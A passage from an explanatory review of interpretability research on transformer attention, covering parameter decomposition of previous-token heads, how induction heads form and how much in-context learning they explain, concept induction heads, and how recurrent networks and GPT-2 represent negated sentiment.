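$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Wx \approx \sum_c u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, called a parameter subcomponent in the paper. It measures how strongly the input $x$ points along the direction $v_c$ and outputs the vector $u_c$ scaled by that amount. There can be more subcomponents than the original matrix has rows or columns, and a remainder term makes up any difference between their sum and the original weights.

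A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. It searches for pieces such that the model can do without most of them on any given input. Goodfire, the company where several of the paper's authors work, gives an example in its *Paper Summary*. A model's weights might encode that Paris is the capital of France, and it should be possible to remove that knowledge on prompts that don't need it.

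Training therefore runs a second network that gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at every token. A piece with importance 1 has to stay as it is, while a piece with importance 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 (removing it) to 1 (keeping it whole), and the model's predictions should hardly change. The training objective penalises both changes in the predictions and marking many pieces as important.

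The unimportant pieces should be removable in any combination, not just all at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unneeded, but removing either one alone shifts the logit by 5. Someone could also invent a separate piece for every training text, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. Removing all the other pieces for each text would then give a perfect score but reveal nothing about the model. Leaving some of them on would expose the problem, because their outputs would add up and ruin the prediction.

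To rule out such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues try random combinations of partial removals. They also run an adversarial search, using gradient ascent to search for the combinations that do the most damage.

The decomposed language model has 67 million parameters and four layers with six heads each, and it uses RoPE. The decomposition has about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 have nonzero importance at a given token. Keeping only those pieces raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. So the pieces reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but not all of it.

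The worst-case condition holds only against a short search. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination of supposedly unneeded pieces, the KL divergence from the original predictions (0 if they are identical) was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, a drastic change in the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a search can exploit small amounts of noise from otherwise inactive circuitry, but they expect that a better decomposition could be considerably more robust.

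### One pair of pieces in several heads

An attention layer stores the query weights of all its heads in one matrix and the key weights in another. A single piece of the query matrix therefore reads one direction from the residual stream and writes a vector for each of the six heads. Some of those vectors could be zero, so the piece could belong to fewer heads.

One query piece and one key piece together contribute this amount to the attention score of head $h$ at distance $d$:

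$$(v_Q \cdot x_i)\;\left(u_Q^{h} \cdot R_d\, u_K^{h}\right)\;(v_K \cdot x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual streams at the two positions, and $R_d$ is the RoPE rotation for that distance. Only the middle factor depends on the head and the distance, and it can be computed from the weights. The head's full score is the sum of these contributions over all pairs of pieces.

L1H1 is the clearest previous-token head in the model and puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Several other heads in its layer also put a substantial share of their attention there. In the same layer, query piece 316 is important on 96.7% of tokens and key piece 329 on 99.8%, and each is the largest piece in its matrix.

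Bushnaq and colleagues first looked at the weights. In L1H1 and other heads, the middle factor for this pair is largest at short distances and weak or negative further back. This fits the account of RoPE models in which queries and keys are nearly constant, so distance determines the score.

They then removed query pieces one at a time. Removing piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly, while removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect on average attention. Piece 316 also pairs with other key pieces, so removing it affects more than previous-token attention. A narrower test subtracted only the contribution of the pair 316 and 329 from the scores on individual prompts. This also destroyed attention to recent tokens in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong.

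Bushnaq and colleagues call this strong evidence that the pair computes previous-token behaviour across several heads. It is strong evidence that the pair drives the attention patterns, but it is less certain that the heads share one mechanism. Six heads could each have learned a nearly constant query on their own by reading the same direction, such as the common component that Cheng and colleagues found in token embeddings. Those six queries would fit exactly into one rank-one piece, and the method's training would favour merging them because it penalises one important piece less than six. Removing the merged piece would then disrupt all six heads at once, as the ablation did.

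Several heads could copy more of the previous token's information than one head if they read different parts of the residual stream. Each head in this model has an internal width of 128, while the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so one head can carry at most a sixth of the stream's dimensions. If the heads all read the same information, the extra heads add only redundancy.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the OV circuits of these heads read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which real data vary. They left out L1H4, which shows little previous-token behaviour. The directions the heads read from overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or slightly less, and the directions they write to overlapped at chance level or slightly more. There were exceptions, such as the complete OV matrices of L1H1 and L1H2, which were more alike than random ones.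 The researchers say only that this "weakly suggests" that the heads carry different information. Unrelated heads would also overlap at chance level, so the comparison is stronger evidence against redundancy than for an organised division of labour. Showing that the division is useful would require finding later components that use the information each head carries.

### What the same heads do with the rest of their attention

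L1H1 has about 40% of its attention left over, and some of it goes to a second behaviour that pairs the same query piece, 316, with a different key piece, 119. Key piece 119 is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and newlines, plus some common words such as "the" and "and". Bushnaq and colleagues describe the pair as attending to syntax boundaries.

Almost every head in the layer takes part, but at different ranges. L1H4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, and L1H0 and L1H5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back. In L1H1, the pair mainly increases how much a boundary token attends to itself. Bushnaq and colleagues guess that knowing the last boundary could help a model close a bracket or tell whether it is inside a quotation. Their evidence for the attention behaviour comes from the weights and from the pair's contribution on example prompts.

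A third behaviour in the layer, detecting phrases such as "it is" and "there is", occurs mostly in other heads. Query piece 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", most of them strongly, but it usually affects the model's output only after a word such as "it", "there" or "here". This is because a query piece can change attention only if a suitable key is present. One suitable key piece responds to "it", and another responds most strongly to "there" and less strongly to "here" and "it".

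The labels are only approximate. The "it is" detector also responds when "it" is in an earlier sentence and has nothing to do with the verb. It doesn't distinguish "it is raining", where "it" refers to nothing, from "it is mine".

These detectors operate mainly in L1H3 and to a lesser extent in L1H5, with almost no contribution from L1H1. This matters for the previous-token result because it shows that the method doesn't automatically spread every behaviour over the whole layer. The worry about merged constant queries remains, however, since the "it is" detector depends on particular words, while the previous-token pair is almost always on.

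### Is the head or the weight piece the better unit?

Treating heads as units is practical because a head's output is easy to remove, and Xu's screen runs on models with more than ten times as many parameters as the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The approach works well for a head that does almost nothing except attend one token back. It works less well for L1H1, because ablating that head would remove its part in the syntax-boundary behaviour along with its previous-token copying, and would leave its neighbours' previous-token attention in place.

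Weight pieces can separate two behaviours in one head and connect one behaviour across several heads. But each piece belongs to a single matrix, so one pair cannot cover previous-token heads in different layers. Xu's previous-token heads in Pythia 1B include L1H3, L3H5 and L6H3, so covering them would take at least three pairs, even if one pair were enough for each layer.

The unit of analysis can also be smaller than a head. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) splits each head's QK matrix into rank-one parts using singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation, and argues that a head can combine these parts to recognise many different things. It also says that simple parts work poorly for heads that test whether two tokens are identical, whatever the token is. This test requires comparing the tokens along many directions at once, so a list of rank-one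 parts may be harder to understand than the whole head.

A commenter on the forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also objected that the method favours pieces that matter on few tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding may be active on many. A respondent on the paper's LessWrong copy cited the previous-token pair as a counterexample, since both of its pieces are important on nearly every token, but conceded that the method would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if all of them were always active. This problem would arise if layer 1 contained several independent previous-token circuits.

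The result also comes from one small model. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, found that training a piece labelled as specific to German worked better than training a wider selection of pieces. This is some evidence that the labels reflect what the pieces do, but the project reused the same model and decomposition and did not test the previous-token pair.

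A more decisive experiment would subtract the pair's contribution from one head at a time and measure the model's predictions as well as its attention. If nearly all the damage came from L1H1, "the previous-token head" would be a fair description of it. If each head's removal harmed different predictions, the heads would be dividing the work. If removing the contribution from any single head did little harm but removing it from all of them did a lot, the heads would be compensating for one another. To test whether the heads share a mechanism or only look alike, one could decompose each head's query weights separately and check whether the joint description still predicts the effects of new ablations better than the separate ones do. Running both methods on Pythia 1B would also help, because its head L3H5 puts almost all its attention on the previous token. A decomposition that still spread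 this behaviour evenly over the heads of layer 3 would be hard to believe.

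## How does a model continue a sequence it has seen before?

Previous-token heads matter mostly because of what later heads do with their output. The best-studied of these later heads is the induction head. If B followed A earlier on and A has just come up again, an induction head raises the logit of B:

$$[A][B]\;\ldots\;[A]\;\rightarrow\;[B]$$

The rule works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred side by side in training, so the head can't rely on a memorised table of common word pairs. Elhage and colleagues found these induction heads in 2021 in a two-layer model with no MLP layers. They are also part of larger circuits, such as the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small.

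### The two heads and how they connect

The circuit consists of two attention heads in different layers:

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer reads A and adds a vector that stands for "A came before me".
2. At the second A, the induction head's QK circuit gives a high score to any position with that mark, so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies B from there and raises its logit.

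B's own identity plays no part in where the head attends. It only affects what the OV circuit copies.

Take the text "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley", where the tokenizer splits the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley". The previous-token head marks every token with the one before it, so the first "ley" carries the mark "'urs' came before me". From the second full stop onwards, the induction head can use these marks:

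| Current token | Matching mark | Where the head attends | Token it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| second "." | "'.' came before me" | first "D" | "D" |
| second "D" | "'D' came before me" | first "urs" | "urs" |
| second "urs" | "'urs' came before me" | first "ley" | "ley" |

The prediction in the first row can be wrong, because "Mrs." could introduce a different surname and the head would still promote "D". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of error in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. As induction heads formed during training, the model became much better at predicting the last token of the repeated phrase "The Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

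The connection between the two heads also shows up in the attention formula. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and let $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ be the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If that head puts all its attention one token back, the residual stream that the induction head reads at position $j$ is

$$x_j = e_j + e_{j-1}W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} + \text{(outputs of other components)}$$

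Putting this into the induction head's score, $x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}$, gives a sum of several terms. The term that produces induction is

$$e_i \left[\,W_{QK}\,(W_{OV}^{\text{prev}})^{\top}\right] e_{j-1}^{\top}$$

This term compares the current token with the token before position $j$, and in an induction circuit it is large when the two are the same. Olsson and colleagues write it as $\text{Id}\otimes h_{\text{prev}}\otimes W$, where $\text{Id}$ means that the query comes from the current position itself, $h_{\text{prev}}$ means that the key has passed through the previous-token head, and $W$ is the matrix that compares the two tokens. For a head that gives a high score to equal tokens, $W$ has positive eigenvalues, as a copying OV table does.

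In K-composition, a head's key depends on an earlier head's output. In Q-composition the query depends on it, and in V-composition the copied vector does.

The circuit needs two layers because an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions it compares. In a one-layer model, the vector at B contains only B's own embedding and perhaps its position. B therefore gets the same score in "A B … A" and "C B … A", although B should come next only in the first. A second head in the same layer doesn't help, since both heads read the residual stream before either has written to it.

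Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence of another route in GPT-2, through Q-composition. In this route, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position vector. The induction head shifts that vector forward by one position and attends to the resulting position, which holds B. This works only if the residual stream contains position vectors, so models that use RoPE can't do it in this form. GPT-2 small probably uses the first route too, because Li found that L4H11's output overlaps with what the model's induction heads compare.

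### From observation to intervention

The evidence from Olsson and colleagues covers models of very different sizes, but the causal part of it comes only from small ones:

| Evidence | Type | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Heads match and copy on repeated random tokens | Observation | Up to 13 billion parameters |
| Induction heads form just as models get better at using context | Correlation | 34 models, up to 13 billion parameters |
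| A change to the architecture shifts when that improvement comes | Causal | One and two layers |
| Removing induction heads makes models worse at using context | Causal | Up to six layers |

Random tokens are a clean test of behaviour, because grammar and meaning don't help the model predict the second copy of a random sequence. Researchers score each head on such sequences in two ways. The copying score measures how far a head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. The prefix-matching score measures whether it attends to the right place. For $s$ random tokens followed by a repeat of them, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write it as

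$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention from the $i$-th token of the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top prefix-matching scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. But this score measures only the QK half of the head. In a normally trained 1-billion-parameter model, Şahin and colleagues found that two of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the token they attended to. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them, also got worse results when it scored only the attention pattern and left out the OV circuit.

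The evidence from training is correlational. Induction heads formed during the same period in which models got better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement by taking the loss at the 50th token of a text, which measures how badly the model predicts that token, and subtracting the loss at the 500th. A larger difference means that the model gains more from the extra context. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The training loss curve also had a visible bump during this period. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

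The timing fits the idea that induction heads cause the improvement, but other heads that use the output of earlier heads could form during the same period of training. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative because larger models have room for more such heads.

Their architecture experiment tests the causal claim by giving each head easy access to the previous token. It replaces the key at position $j$ with a learned mixture of two keys:

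$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. With these "smeared" keys a single layer can perform induction, because the key at B now contains information about A. One-layer models then showed the improvement they had lacked before, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This is good evidence that access to the previous token was the missing ingredient in the smallest models. A model with dozens of layers could still have other ways to use context.

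The ablations are stronger evidence. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain from context. In small models with MLP layers, the ablations show that induction heads contribute to this gain, but Olsson and colleagues call the evidence that the heads account for most of it only suggestive. They ran no ablations on their large models because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than model size.

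Later work hasn't made the explanation much simpler. *Reading Without a Reader* removed the top induction head from each of its eight models and concluded that these heads have a causal role in copying from context. But removing the MLP block in the same layer had as large an effect on the copying measure, or larger. In Pythia-70m, for instance, the effect was 2.16 for the MLP block and 1.41 for the head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, likewise ties the causal result to the attention-only model and says the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

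### Testing the steps themselves

A causal scrubbing study tested the three steps above, which the ablations don't test, in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. It used texts that end in a token after which induction tends to be useful. The model's loss on the next token rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text instead of the real one.

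The study then fed the real text to the induction heads only along the paths that the hypothesis names, and the unrelated text along all the others. If the hypothesis covers everything the heads use, the loss should return to 0.160. The simple account makes three claims about the inputs to an induction head:

- the query depends only on the embedding of the current token;
- the key depends only on the previous-token head's copy of the token before;
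- the value, which is the vector the head copies, depends only on the embedding of the attended token.

Tested together, these claims recovered only 35% of the gap, which leaves the loss at about 0.194. The study then added to the account step by step:

| Account | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
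| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also adds heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also adds exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first addition is needed because most first-layer heads give some attention to the current token, which changes its vector in a predictable way. An induction head that learned to read the changed vector will do worse if it gets the bare embedding.

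The second addition changes the algorithm itself. When "Mrs. Dursley" appears again, both the "urs" and the "D" before it match the earlier occurrence. A head that uses both matches can make a stronger prediction than one that finds an isolated "urs" in some other word.

The third addition concerns three first-layer heads that often attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Those copies all have the same embedding, so the heads' output is much the same as if they had attended only to the current token. Modeling the heads that way still recovers most of the loss.

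The last addition covers cases where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the head tends to skip the apostrophe and attend from "ve" to "I". After "a" or "an", it often attends two tokens back.

The refined account leaves the loss at about 0.166, close to the original. A looser version leaves the attention patterns of the previous-token head and the same-token heads untouched. It recovers 91% but is less specific about what those heads do. The simple account seems to have the right heads and the right kind of operation, but it leaves out much of what the heads match on. The 89% applies only to texts chosen because induction helps there, and the recovered share across all tokens is lower.

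### How the parts form

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied why the circuit forms abruptly rather than gradually, using a two-layer, attention-only model and a much simpler task. Each sequence shows two images of written characters, each followed by a random label, and then one of the two images again. After "A 0 B 1 A", the correct answer is 0. For a long stretch of training, the model splits its prediction between the two labels it has just seen, which gives 50% accuracy. The loss then falls quickly, and accuracy reaches 99.99%.

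Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the circuit in their finished form from the start of training, a method they call clamping, and observed how the model learned the rest. Giving the model a perfect previous-token attention pattern changed little. Fixing everything the first layer does shortened the transition from about 200,000 training steps to about 75,000. When they fixed the whole matching operation, so that the model only had to learn to copy the label to the output, it learned smoothly from the start, without a plateau.

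They conclude that three parts have to develop together: copying the previous token forward, matching the query to the key, and copying the label to the output. A simplified version of their toy model shows why this can produce a plateau. Suppose that the strengths of the three parts are $a$, $b$ and $c$, and that training minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. The push on $a$ is then

$$bc\,(1-abc)$$

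If all three start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are at 1 instead, it is 0.9, about ninety times as large. Each part learns slowly while the other two are weak, and the whole circuit learns faster once all three have grown a little.

The timing of the change also depends on the data. The model took longer to learn matching when there were more kinds of images, and longer to learn copying when there were more labels. The effect on copying is more surprising, because earlier explanations focused on matching and treated copying as the easy part.

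The trained model had several induction heads, which were largely redundant. It reached about 98% accuracy when the strongest, Head 3, was the only second-layer head left on, and did about as well when only Head 3 was switched off. Removing any one of the weaker heads had almost no effect. The induction heads took input from three previous-token heads, with no one-to-one pairing.

Induction heads may compensate for one another in language models too. In Pythia 160M, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that some heads' induction scores fell while others' rose, whereas in Pythia 14M the scores mostly moved in the same direction.

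A model's random initial weights may help determine which heads become induction heads. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. The highest prefix-matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is still very low, but the heads that responded most were among the top five at the end of training.

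### How much in-context learning does induction explain?

In-context learning means that a model uses its prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Many other researchers measure few-shot accuracy: they put a few worked examples in the prompt, such as "hot: cold, big: small, wet:", and check whether the model answers "dry". Much of the disagreement about induction heads comes from the difference between these measures.

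Literal copying can't produce "dry" because the word isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models also perform a looser operation, in which the earlier pair only has to resemble the current one. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that copied random sequences and also helped translate between English, French and German. Another head attended to earlier lines with the same structure. For "January bird", it mainly attended to "April fish", another month and animal, rather than "grey bird", which shares a word. It put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions.

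"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, but calls its evidence preliminary and indirect.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the claim against a rival explanation based on function vectors. A function vector is written by some of the model's heads and represents the task shown in the prompt, such as "give the opposite". Adding it to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task. To find the heads that write function vectors, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

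In 12 models of between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, the top 2% of function-vector heads barely overlapped with the top 2% of induction heads, and in seven of the models they didn't overlap at all. But each type usually scored higher than 90% of a model's heads on the measure used to identify the other type. Ablating induction heads can therefore remove function-vector heads by accident.

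To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads intact, and then ablated function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy badly, while ablating the induction heads hurt it about as much as ablating random heads. In the smallest model, ablating either type reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

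On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, losing induction heads did more damage in all but the smaller models, although the difference shrank as the models grew. So the two papers contradict each other much less than their conclusions suggest. Induction heads do help large models predict later tokens in a long text, but that gain is weak evidence about whether a model can learn a task from ten examples.

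*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in an ordinary model, in one that gained layers during training, and in one that runs the same layers several times. It also found that, after the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads does more harm at early positions, and the harm then levels off. The harm from removing induction heads keeps growing with position, as one would expect if a longer text contains more to copy.

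Ablating a trained model can't show whether it needed induction heads to learn its other abilities. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, while no function-vector heads turned into induction heads. They speculated that induction helps models develop function-vector heads.

To test this, Şahin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters and left out of the training loss any token that the model could have predicted by continuing an earlier pair. This excluded 32% of the training tokens. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model, and the abrupt change did not occur.

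On 34 few-shot tasks that require something beyond the prompt, however, it scored 19.5% on average, against 20.6% for the normal model. Part of the normal model's score came from examples that happened to contain the right answer. Without such examples, the normal model scored 15.1% and the model trained against copying scored 22.1%. The smaller number of training tokens can't explain the loss of copying, because a control model trained with equally many tokens excluded at random still repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy after 5,000 steps.

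This is the best evidence so far that models can learn few-shot tasks without the abrupt change. Some heads still matched earlier tokens, so it doesn't show that models can learn these tasks without any induction. The accuracies are also low, and the main comparison uses one training run of each kind, though two more pairs of runs and a larger model gave similar results.

### Copying by meaning

Text often repeats in meaning but not token by token. A translation, for example, uses different tokens, and often a different number of them. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words. The word "waxwing" splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", so a head that copies one token at a time should at first make only "w" more likely. If patching in a head's output at that point also makes "ax" more likely two tokens ahead, the head is probably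 copying the whole word.

They found such heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and called them concept induction heads. These heads tend to attend to the last token of the next word, while an ordinary induction head attends to the next token. Hardly any heads belonged to both types.

Removing the ordinary induction heads from Llama-2-7b stopped it from copying lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate and give synonyms. Removing the concept induction heads made it worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but didn't affect its copying of nonsense tokens. The model could still copy English words after either removal, presumably because both types of head can copy them. Three of the models showed this pattern clearly, and Pythia-6.9b showed it less clearly.

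Models that should have copied a passage exactly began to paraphrase it when 32 ordinary induction heads were removed. For example, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a one-line list expression with the same purpose.

These results support part of what Olsson and colleagues proposed, since the models have heads that match and copy by meaning. But Olsson and colleagues stressed that the same heads both copied random tokens and translated, whereas Feucht and colleagues found mostly separate heads for these two tasks. Exceptions include a head in Llama-2-7b that attends to both the next token and the end of the next word.

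Concept induction heads also differ from function-vector heads in that they carry a word's meaning rather than the instruction for what to do with it. Feucht and colleagues took activations from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese to Chinese. When they patched the concept induction heads, the model output the Chinese word for "child". When they patched the function-vector heads, the model kept the second prompt's word but changed the output language. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that the same function-vector heads drive the answer in both open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

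Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line between function vectors and induction. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studied abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first whatever the items are. It identified "symbolic induction heads", which appear to match the pattern rather than the tokens. Adding a function vector for ABA to Gemma 2-2B raised the model's accuracy without examples from 1% to 86%. With these heads ablated, the vector still raised accuracy to 65%, and for the pattern ABB the ablation made no difference. The vector therefore seems able to replace most of these heads' output.

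The paper also cites an earlier finding that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are largely the same, with a correlation of 0.82. If that holds in other models, Yin and Steinhardt's ablations rule out token copying as the main source of few-shot accuracy in larger models, but they don't show whether that accuracy comes from induction over more abstract patterns.

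## How can a network detect that sentiment has been negated?

An induction head copies a token that the text already contains. Negation needs a different operation, because "not" has to change the effect of another word. In a review, "good" sounds positive and "bad" sounds negative, but putting "not" before either word reverses its sentiment.

### Why adding up word scores fails

The simplest sentiment classifier is a bag-of-words model. It gives each word a fixed score, adds up the scores and calls the text positive if the total is above zero. Let "good" have the score $g > 0$, "bad" the score $b < 0$ and "not" the score $n$. To get both negated phrases right, the model needs

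$$n + g < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad n + b > 0$$

The first condition requires $n$ to be less than $-g$, which is negative, and the second requires it to be greater than $-b$, which is positive, so no number meets both. For example, if "good" scores 2 and "bad" scores −2, then $n = -3$ correctly gives "not good" a negative total, −1, but it gives "not bad" a total of −5, which should be positive.

Adding a constant to every total doesn't help, because "good" must still score above "bad", which requires $g > b$, and "not bad" must score above "not good", which requires $b > g$. A final step that preserves the order of the totals, such as turning them into probabilities, can't remove this contradiction.

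The model needs a term that depends on both words together. Let $s$ be 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and let $m$ be 1 after "not" and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{score} = s - 2ms$$

gives 1 for "good", −1 for "bad", −1 for "not good" and 1 for "not bad". The term $-2ms$ is an interaction between the two words. The "keep … in bay" error that Elhage and colleagues explained has the same cause.

The argument also applies inside a transformer, because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose a head copies the information "there was a 'not'" to the position of "good". If that copy and the embedding of "good" both affect the logits only directly, the same contradiction arises as with the bag of words. Some component, such as an MLP layer or a later attention head, has to respond to the combination. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), which studies negated factual categories in models with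 7 to 9 billion parameters, also concludes that addition alone can't explain negation.

### How a recurrent network reads words differently after "not"

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) gave an early account of such an interaction in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. They studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and store what they have read in a single state vector. The networks classified reviews as positive or negative. The main example was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, trained on Yelp reviews.

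Earlier work had shown that these networks store the running sentiment as a position along a line in the space of possible states. "Good" and "bad" move the state in opposite directions along this line. This is still addition, which gives the same result whatever order the words come in. The GRU must do more than this, because its accuracy fell by about 4% when Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of the test reviews.

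To isolate the effect of "not", they built a toy language. Its ordinary words have values of −2 (such as "awful"), −1 ("bad"), 0 ("the"), 1 ("good") or 2 ("awesome"). A word like "extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and a word like "not" reverses the sign of the next four. They generated random texts of 50 words and trained networks to output the running total after each word. A trained network counted "not the the good" as −1.

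In this network, negation works as follows:

1. "Not" pushes the state sideways, off the line.
2. Away from the line, the network responds differently to its next input.
3. "Good" now moves the state in the negative direction along the line, and "bad" moves it in the positive direction.
4. The state returns to the line after four words, and the negation ends.

"Extremely" also pushes the state off the line, but only for one word. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the two components of the state most involved in processing "not", the effect of "not" on "bad" disappeared.

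They describe the mechanism with a formula. Let $d$ be the displacement of the state from the line, and let $J_0$ be the matrix that describes how the network responds to an input when the state is on the line. Away from the line, the response to the next word $x$ is approximately

$$\Big(J_0 + \sum_p (d \cdot m_p)\,A_p\Big)\,x$$

Each $m_p$ is a direction away from the line, and each $A_p$ is a fixed matrix that changes the response. The displacement caused by "not" multiplies the vector for the next word, so this is an interaction, which is needed because addition alone can't account for negation. In the Yelp network, three such terms capture 98% of the variation in how modifier words change the response.

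The real reviews came without a list of modifiers, so the researchers searched for them by measuring how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's response to the next input. "Not", "never", "very" and "definitely" scored above their threshold. So did some less obvious words, including "zero", "two" and "poisoning".

The states that follow these modifiers lie close to a plane, with two dimensions explaining 96.2% of their variance. Words like "not" push the state towards one side of the plane and words like "extremely" push it towards the other. The effect fades with an average time constant of 2.6 tokens along one dimension and 4.3 tokens along the other. The 96.2% doesn't measure how much of the network's behaviour depends on the plane.

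To test that dependence, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the state that lay in the modifier subspace after every word, treating the subspace as three-dimensional. The network could still add up ordinary words, but it scored "This movie is not awesome" much like "This movie is awesome". Its accuracy on the whole test set fell about as much as it had with shuffled words, while removing three random dimensions had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that the network needs the subspace to process context, since the random control makes it unlikely that general damage caused the drop.

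They then added the mechanism to a bag-of-words model. For each of 400 modifier words, the new model learns a strength and a rate at which the word's effect fades. In one version, a modifier scales the ordinary scores of the words after it. In another, every word has extra scores that count only after a modifier.

| Model | Yelp accuracy | IMDB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 89.47% |
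| Modifiers scale the ordinary scores | 94.76% | 89.90% |
| Modifiers switch on extra scores | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| Extra scores, plus effects at the start and end of a review | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |

On Yelp, the best of these models closes about 90% of the gap between the bag of words and the GRU. Only part of this gain comes from negation, because the modifiers include intensifiers and the last version also weights words near the start and end of a review differently. The plain bag of words already classifies most reviews correctly, presumably because a review contains many words and a few misread negations rarely change the sign of the total.

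The version with extra scores does better than the one that scales the ordinary scores. This fits a finding from linguistics, cited by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, that negation acts more like a shift than a multiplication. "Not terrible" is weaker praise than "terrible" is criticism. A simple bag of words still can't capture this shift, because the direction of the shift depends on the word that follows "not".

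Two other recurrent designs with gates, which control how much of the old state the network keeps, also processed modifiers. A recurrent network without gates did not, and it scored slightly lower than the bag-of-words model on Yelp. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo suspect that the network without gates was too hard to train, since the mechanism doesn't require gates.

### A sentiment direction in GPT-2 small

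A transformer doesn't have to compress the whole text into one state, and a language model learns to predict the next token without any sentiment labels, but it could still represent sentiment simply. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a single direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream with positive words towards one end and negative words towards the other.

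The prompts had the form "I thought this movie was …, I … it. Conclusion: This movie is", with the gaps filled by either a positive adjective and verb or a negative adjective and verb. K-means, one of the five methods, sorts the vectors at 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into two clusters without using the labels, then takes the direction from one cluster's centre to the other's. The other four methods gave similar directions. In the first layer, the cosine similarity between any two of the five directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

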